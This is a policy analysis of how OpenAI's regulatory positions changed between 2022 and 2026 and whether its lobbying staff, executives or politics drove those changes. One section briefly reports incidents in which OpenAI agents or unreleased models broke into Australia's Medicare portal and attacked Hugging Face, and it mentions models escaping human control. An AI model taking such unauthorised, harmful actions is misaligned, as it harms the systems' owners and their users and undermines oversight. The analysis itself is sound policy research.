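| Superintelligence post, May 2023 | Support | Support | Silent | Silent | Support |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Silent | Conditional | Silent | Silent | Conditional |
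| Economic Blueprint, January 2025 | Silent | Conditional | Silent | Support | Conditional |
| AI Action Plan submission, March 2025 | Silent | Conditional | Oppose | Support | Conditional |
| Senate testimony, May 2025 | Oppose | Silent | Silent | Support | Silent |
| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | Oppose | Support | Support | Conditional | Support |
| Policy agenda, June 2026 | Silent | Support | Silent | Conditional | Support |

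OpenAI's clearest reversal was on whether a company should need the government's permission to release a model. The defence that its models were still below the threshold for licensing is much weaker for 2026 than for 2025. The tests it proposed were only for the most capable models, as the licences had been in 2023. It also now saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and thought this might become the most consequential frontier safety issue of the decade. OpenAI could reply that its models were still not superintelligent, and it did want CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later. But it named no level of capability at which the government should be able to stop a release. That was the strongest power its founders had recommended in 2023, and the company no longer wanted it, although models were now closer to the kind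 that had worried them.

OpenAI asked for protection from liability in March 2025, but opposed "blanket safe harbors" in June 2026, a few weeks after it had dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill. The change is real but narrow, because opposing "blanket" safe harbors leaves room for smaller exemptions, such as protection for a developer that follows an approved standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, credited OpenAI with one of the first comprehensive frameworks from any frontier developer, but found that it had stated liability as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable rule. The institute considered this gap serious because liability would give the other duties consequences.

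OpenAI's position on outside testing changed twice. Altman recommended required tests in 2023, Lehane offered voluntary ones in 2025, and OpenAI asked for required tests again in 2026. The 2026 proposal is more detailed than the 2023 one because it names an agency and describes a process, but under it a developer that failed the tests would no longer risk losing a licence.

OpenAI has asked Congress to override state rules on frontier safety since January 2025, but it has changed the terms it proposes. It first proposed exempting companies from those rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Under its 2026 blueprint, Congress would have to establish a comprehensive federal framework before overriding the states, and states would keep their powers over matters such as children's safety and electricity.

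OpenAI did not specify whether a framework would be "in place" once Congress passed the law or only when CAISI was ready to test models. In the first case, state safety laws could disappear years before the federal tests began. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a related concern that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the slower parts of the plan.

OpenAI's later emphasis on China was consistent with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said he wanted America to keep its lead in AI, though he gave the subject much less space than Lehane did in 2025. In the 2026 blueprint, OpenAI still wanted to protect that lead, but now presented this partly as a safety measure. It also asked the government to strengthen export controls and close loopholes, whereas in 2025 it had wanted looser controls for friendly countries.

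OpenAI's general explanation for such changes is that the future of AI is unpredictable. One of the five principles in its June agenda is to "be prepared to update our positions as we learn more". This is sensible for any company working on new technology, but it could justify a change in any direction. The blueprint's more specific explanation, that models had begun to speed up AI research, is a better reason for OpenAI to ask for more oversight in 2026 than it did in 2025, but not a reason to want a weaker regulator than it wanted in 2023.

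### Safety language and the agent incidents

OpenAI was writing about severe risks again before its best-known agent incidents. The June blueprint is dated more than two weeks before one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal and about a month before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, so neither incident can explain it.

OpenAI's language also changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Altman and his co-founders wrote about "existential risk" from superintelligence. In early 2025 Lehane wrote mostly about criminals, spies and China. The 2026 blueprint covers both misuse and models that escape human control, but it uses the vocabulary of national security and refers to "catastrophic outcomes". Some of this vocabulary may come from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, and on "critical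 safety incident" response, a term from California's SB 53. OpenAI had to address both subjects whether or not its leaders had become more worried.

The incidents exposed a gap in the June proposals. OpenAI had asked that developers be required to report incidents involving "deployed models", and that CAISI test models before public release. The models that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were unreleased, so a developer could have complied with both rules without telling anyone about either attack. The blueprint also included periodic outside assessments of how developers use and monitor powerful models internally. These might have revealed weak controls, but would not have required developers to warn the victims promptly.

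In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Its earlier safety proposals had concentrated on checking models before public release, but the incidents seem to have led it to also seek rules for models still inside the company.

Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead an international group that would coordinate AI standards. OpenAI made the proposal on 21 September, during the week of the UN General Assembly, while Washington was cautiously discussing AI with China and considering a hotline between the two countries. It had already suggested a US-led coalition on safety standards in January 2025, presenting it as an alternative to a patchwork of state and foreign rules. The coalition would be much weaker than the authority OpenAI's founders described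 in 2023, which could have inspected laboratories and restricted what they deployed.

In September 2026, Altman moved closer to the founders' 2023 suggestion of an annual limit on the growth of AI capability. He backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios. Altman's support did not commit OpenAI to a particular limit. Nor does it show that he accepts government power to block risky training, which was part of the detailed plan Amodei published only in November. Lehane, who had begun the 2025 blueprint by criticising a speed limit for cars, was by then promoting "speed limits" for AI.

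On 29 September OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord goes beyond the 2023 White House commitments by requiring outside auditors by a fixed date. It is weaker than the annual audits OpenAI asked Congress in June to require, because it is voluntary. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

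## Whether the staff changed the company's positions

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed it in 2025, and in 2026 asked for mandatory testing without a government veto. Its Global Affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and kept hiring. The new staff may have caused the changes in position, but at least three other explanations are plausible.

### Four explanations and what they predict

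The new staff may have changed OpenAI's positions. Chris Lehane and several of the people who joined after him had spent years helping companies resist or soften regulation, while the researchers who left had studied AI's risks for years. Executives are busy, so whoever drafts a position has a large say in it. If the staff caused the changes, OpenAI's positions should have shifted soon after important hires, moved towards what those people had argued elsewhere, and then stayed the same until the next important hire. Former colleagues should also remember arguments that the newcomers won.

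Sam Altman and other executives may instead have made the decisions themselves, for commercial reasons, and hired people to carry them out. A licensing requirement for very powerful models would probably have cost OpenAI nothing in May 2023, because GPT-4 seems to have fallen below the threshold. Delaying a release became more expensive as revenue grew. If so, OpenAI's requests would depend on how much a rule would cost it at the time. Executives would announce the main changes, sometimes before the relevant staff arrived, and the same staff would argue for opposite positions in different years.

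Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 could also explain much of the change in OpenAI's positions. Joe Biden's officials had wanted safety commitments from AI companies, while Trump's wanted faster development. OpenAI needed federal help with energy, chip exports and contracts whichever party was in power, so it had reason to ask each administration for what it was willing to give. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's positions should have changed abruptly between the election and spring 2025, other AI companies should have made similar changes, and OpenAI should have disagreed little with the White House afterwards.

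OpenAI may also have wanted much the same thing all along, to release models when it chose under one light set of rules, and changed only its public tone. Altman's 2023 testimony would then be an attempt to make a good first impression on Congress, and the 2026 blueprint a response to public anger. If so, OpenAI's private papers from different years should resemble one another more than its speeches do, and the rules it publicly asked for should contain exceptions that make them easy to follow.

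More than one of these can be true. An executive might accept a lobbyist's proposal because an election had made it useful.

### Which came first

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Policy staff at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Lighter EU duties on general-purpose systems | Anna Makanju in charge of a very small team |
| May 2023 | Licensing of the most powerful models | Makanju in charge; three people at the start of the year |
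| August 2024 | Federal regulation instead of California's SB 1047 | Lehane four months at the company; 35 people in June |
| January 2025 | Preemption in return for voluntary tests | Lehane in charge |
| May 2025 | No government approval before release | Lehane in charge |
| June 2026 | Required federal tests, without a veto | Lehane in charge; Ann O'Leary hired in January |
| August 2026 | A stronger SB 53 in California | Three state hires announced two weeks later |

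The 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act shows that OpenAI didn't need a large staff to resist a rule. But Makanju had led public policy since 2021 and may well have overseen the paper, so it isn't evidence that policy staff were irrelevant.

Lehane's role in the letter against SB 1047 is harder to determine. Jason Kwon sent the letter in the same month that Lehane is first known to have held Makanju's old job. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took over policy. If so, the executives or Makanju's team probably made the decision. Lehane could still have influenced it informally, because he was already a vice president and had advised Altman for more than a year before joining.

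Lehane's earlier advisory work makes hiring dates less useful for testing whether staff changed the company's positions. He was probably already advising Altman when Altman asked the Senate to consider licensing. If so, either Altman ignored his objections or Lehane did not firmly oppose licensing at the time. He may have changed his mind later, or gained more influence once he ran the department.

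The 2026 change is a better test because the same person was in charge throughout. Lehane introduced the January 2025 blueprint, which offered voluntary testing, and still led the team nearly seventeen months later when OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing. His convictions can't easily explain both positions.

The staff below him did change. O'Leary's move to OpenAI became public on 13 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026), so she could have worked on the June blueprint. She had worked for Governor Newsom and advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and might already have favored stronger regulation. But nobody has publicly credited her with the change, and OpenAI had announced its child-safety deal with Common Sense Media four days before her hiring became public.

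OpenAI probably took its tougher line in California before the staff hired to cover the states joined. On 21 August 2026, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, and Curi reported the three hires on 5 September. They could have influenced the change only if they started work well before their hiring was announced.

Trump's election explains OpenAI's position in January 2025 better than its positions before or after. Ten weeks after the vote, OpenAI proposed preemption in return for voluntary tests, and in March Lehane discussed a list of requests, including preemption, at the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project. But Kwon had opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and in June 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory tests when Trump had just chosen voluntary ones. Farrell (2026) covered that disagreement in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*.

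Companies may prepare for the next government as well as please the current one. VandeHei and Allen reported that Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats before the midterms. They described OpenAI's proposals for the new Congress as partly new and partly "repackaged". The election therefore explains OpenAI's publicity drive in November better than it explains the positions the company had already taken in June.

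The government had also begun to interfere with particular models. Axios reported in July 2026 that the government had delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model, and that Commerce Department export controls had made Anthropic's models unavailable. A company facing delays of unknown length might prefer a law with a testing deadline and no veto, which is what OpenAI's June blueprint proposed. This is one of the better commercial explanations for the change, though it fails if the delays began only after OpenAI had written the blueprint.

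### Anthropic's larger lobbying budget

A bigger lobbying operation does not seem to make an AI company resist regulation more. Anthropic disclosed $3.53 million in federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 59% more than OpenAI's $2.22 million. Before California passed SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI did not. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block risky training, a stronger power than any in OpenAI's June blueprint.

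The link between spending and resistance to regulation looks even weaker when Meta is included. Meta spent more on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed. Anthropic, which spent the second most, asked for the strictest rules. OpenAI spent the least and took a position somewhere between theirs.

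Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and lobbying budgets are an imperfect measure of staff. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to spend. Its second-quarter filing covered export controls and Defense Department purchasing as well as safety standards, so some of the money probably went toward defending its ability to do business. The comparison shows that a company can lobby heavily and still ask for strict rules, but OpenAI's lobbyists could still have influenced its positions.

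The comparison also suggests that the change of administration does not fully explain OpenAI's positions, since Anthropic faced the same officials and responded differently. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then took a contract for classified work in late February 2026, saying it had obtained similar limits.

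Their leaders are a more promising explanation. Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's first policy director, were among Anthropic's founders, so the people who set its strategy had been thinking about AI policy for years. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an October 2026 interview in which Altman was asked how OpenAI's approach differed from Anthropic's stricter one. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The remark fits OpenAI's opposition to a government veto, and Altman presented it as the company's belief rather than a political necessity.

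Anthropic's proposals may serve its own interests too, so it is fair to object to treating it as a disinterested company. A reputation for caution can attract customers, and rules based on what Anthropic already does would cost it less than a competitor that had to catch up. But this objection does little to support the idea that staff size shaped the companies' positions, because commercial interest would then explain both.

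### Research on corporate influence

Some research examines why AI companies support regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Wei showed interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two co-authors then sorted the transcripts independently.

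| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials to focus on competition with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Paying for research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
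| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for friendly candidates |

Global Affairs teams routinely set agendas and advocate for policies, but executives have more status with officials. An employee of a European think tank told the researchers that officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, also discuss how Altman promotes OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders. OpenAI's lobbyists may therefore depend on Altman to get attention, which would give him a further advantage in any internal disagreement about what to lobby for.

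The counts show how often the experts raised a channel, not how much it changed policy. Some are also out of date. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, but the interviews took place about eighteen months before Leading the Future launched.

The interviewees disagreed about companies' motives for supporting regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large firms wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would raise competitors' costs but not their own. Grant-makers at a foundation suggested that companies may back rules when a rival is doing something unpopular. OpenAI's June blueprint fits the staffer's suspicion fairly well, because OpenAI already published safety frameworks and worked with the federal testing body.

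Most interviewees were more worried about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed competition, and two of them doubted that AI developers were pursuing rules that shut out competitors or would gain from them. One reason for doubt was that developers' products were not yet commercially successful. This argument was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer applies to OpenAI.

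Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Their interviewees were therefore poorly placed to know who decides a company's positions. The study is about how companies influence governments, and it can only suggest motives for what happens inside OpenAI.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments allow it. It found evidence of lobbying, large donations, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. It also looked at campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for ways to prevent capture. The study puts OpenAI's hiring in a wider pattern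 but, like the earlier study, doesn't show whether the people OpenAI hired changed the company's positions.

### Public and private requests

Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies support AI regulation in public but support it much less in private. This appears to favour the view that only OpenAI's tone changed, but it adds little independent evidence about OpenAI, because one of the two reports they cite is the TIME investigation of OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials.

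The EU paper differs in spirit from Altman's Senate testimony eight months later, though the two are compatible. OpenAI had privately resisted imminent duties, while the licences Altman publicly proposed were for the future.

In 2026, OpenAI's known private requests matched its public ones more closely than before. The requests Altman planned to make to Congress in June matched the blueprint, and OpenAI's endorsement of annual audits in Illinois was a change of substance as well as tone. In its June statement, OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by "what we say and do publicly". That standard is sensible for holding the company to its promises, but it is little help in finding out whether its lobbyists ask for something else in private.

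Two critics think OpenAI has always aimed to help write whatever rules emerge. Stan argued that its positions no longer look contradictory if the goal is "who holds the pen". Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about the whole industry in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. Kak said public fear of AI had made it untenable for technology executives to oppose all regulation, so they were trying to get into "the driver's seat".

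This accounts well for OpenAI's habit of bringing its own draft, as it did with the child-safety measure in California, but less well for the drafts' contents. OpenAI also wanted to help write the rules in 2025, when it proposed voluntary tests.

### What insiders describe

The closest thing to testimony from someone who lost an argument about OpenAI's position comes from the dispute over SB 1047. A former employee told Lapowsky that the company's opposition surprised some longtime staff, who considered the bill fairly light. In early September 2024, a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to support it. The former employee blamed a policy operation that had "gone too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people inside the company supported.

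This evidence is anonymous, but it does support the idea that the policy staff had gained influence of their own. But Kwon had sent OpenAI's letter against the bill, so at least one senior executive approved of opposing it. Kwon also told employees they could sign the open letter, which allowed dissent without changing the company's position. OpenAI reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed for a veto. It declined to comment on those plans, but if the report is true, the decision must have involved people well outside the policy team.

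A company spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that OpenAI relies on "technical input in forming our policy positions". She didn't explain who decides when the technical staff disagree with the lobbyists. On the child-safety measure, she said Lehane had led the decision to propose a rival to Common Sense Media's version. This is the clearest public case of a policy executive deciding what law OpenAI would propose, though it concerned one state measure rather than the company's view of frontier models.

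Researchers may have helped bring safety rules back into OpenAI's proposals in 2026. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) attributed the April industrial policy paper to the Global Affairs team. But the research scientist who led the project told The Deep View that researchers had formed working groups on its topics and developed the paper with the policy team. OpenAI then included the paper's ideas for audits and incident reporting in its June blueprint. If the scientist's account is right, researchers had some influence on the positions the lobbyists promoted.

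Staff outside Global Affairs may also have changed OpenAI's position by complaining, as with the Illinois liability bill.

In the essay explaining his departure, Miles Brundage called executives and the board "the audience of my advice", which implies that they made the decisions. He also warned that racing against autocratic countries makes developers more likely to neglect safety. Five months later, Lehane built OpenAI's submission to the White House around competition with China. New staff may have replaced Brundage's advice with their own, but it is equally possible that the executives had stopped wanting his.

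Sarah Shoker's account suggests that executives shaped the company's positions more than the staff did. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules for military customers. OpenAI banned all military use when Shoker joined in 2021, and relaxed the ban in 2024. Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that AI companies keep such rules vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve "optionality". Shoker had inside knowledge of the process but relied only on public reporting for the essay. The rules applied to OpenAI's customers, so they are only indirect evidence of what the company asked of governments.

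Sarah Yager gives a more hopeful account of influence from within. She became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, after thirty years of work on military matters. OpenAI had approached her shortly after signing its Defense Department contract. Forlini (2026) reported from a conference that October, in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, that Yager had feared the job was what her interviewer called a "branding exercise". She took it after speaking to employees, especially younger ones who were worried about what they were building.

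Yager said she had since brought in international experts to test the models with prompts about very dangerous situations. Engineers then adjusted the models based on the answers. She also worked with researchers on how the models respond to questions about the laws of war. She said nobody had run such an exercise before. She added that she did not want "an AI company telling me what is good".

Her account is specific, and four months is a short time in which to change a product. But she is a current employee describing her own success, and she gave no test results from before and after the changes. She also joined after the contract was signed, so she had no part in the decision to supply the military, though she could influence how a model answers a question about the Geneva Conventions. OpenAI's *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)*, an advertisement for what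 appears to be her job, lists feeding lessons into future "governance, product, and policy decisions" among the duties. Her role could therefore extend to OpenAI's positions on military AI, but none of the changes she described involved a request to a government.

Elon Musk's lawsuit put some of OpenAI's internal documents before a court, but they concerned its original purpose rather than its policy positions. The three-week trial in spring 2026 covered Greg Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in the first two weeks, even on OpenAI's purpose. No document from the trial is known to show who chose OpenAI's position on licensing, SB 1047 or preemption.

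### How well the evidence supports each explanation

| Explanation | Support | What it explains best | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and commercial interests decided | Fairly strong | The end of support for licensing; tests without a veto | Why OpenAI accepted costly audits when it did |
| The new staff changed the positions | Moderate for methods, weak for main positions | Reverse federalism; the child-safety measure | The 2022 EU paper; the reversal on testing under Lehane |
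| The 2025 change of administration | Moderate for 2025, weak otherwise | Patriotic language; the voluntary tests offered in January 2025 | The SB 1047 letter; the disagreement with Trump in 2026 |
| Only the public tone changed | Moderate for 2022–23, weak for 2026 | The contrast between the EU paper and the Senate testimony | Support for required tests and annual audits |

The commercial explanation is too easy to support, because critics can find a selfish motive for almost any request. They can say OpenAI supports licensing to burden smaller competitors, or opposes it to release products sooner. The rating is therefore based more on what executives did. Altman personally asked for licensing and later opposed requiring government approval, and Kwon argued against SB 1047 under his own name.

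The weak rating for the new staff partly reflects how little outsiders can see. If Lehane privately persuaded Altman in 2024 to abandon licensing, Altman would still have been the one to announce it. Lehane has clearly shaped how OpenAI pursues its aims, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would have kept asking for licences without him.
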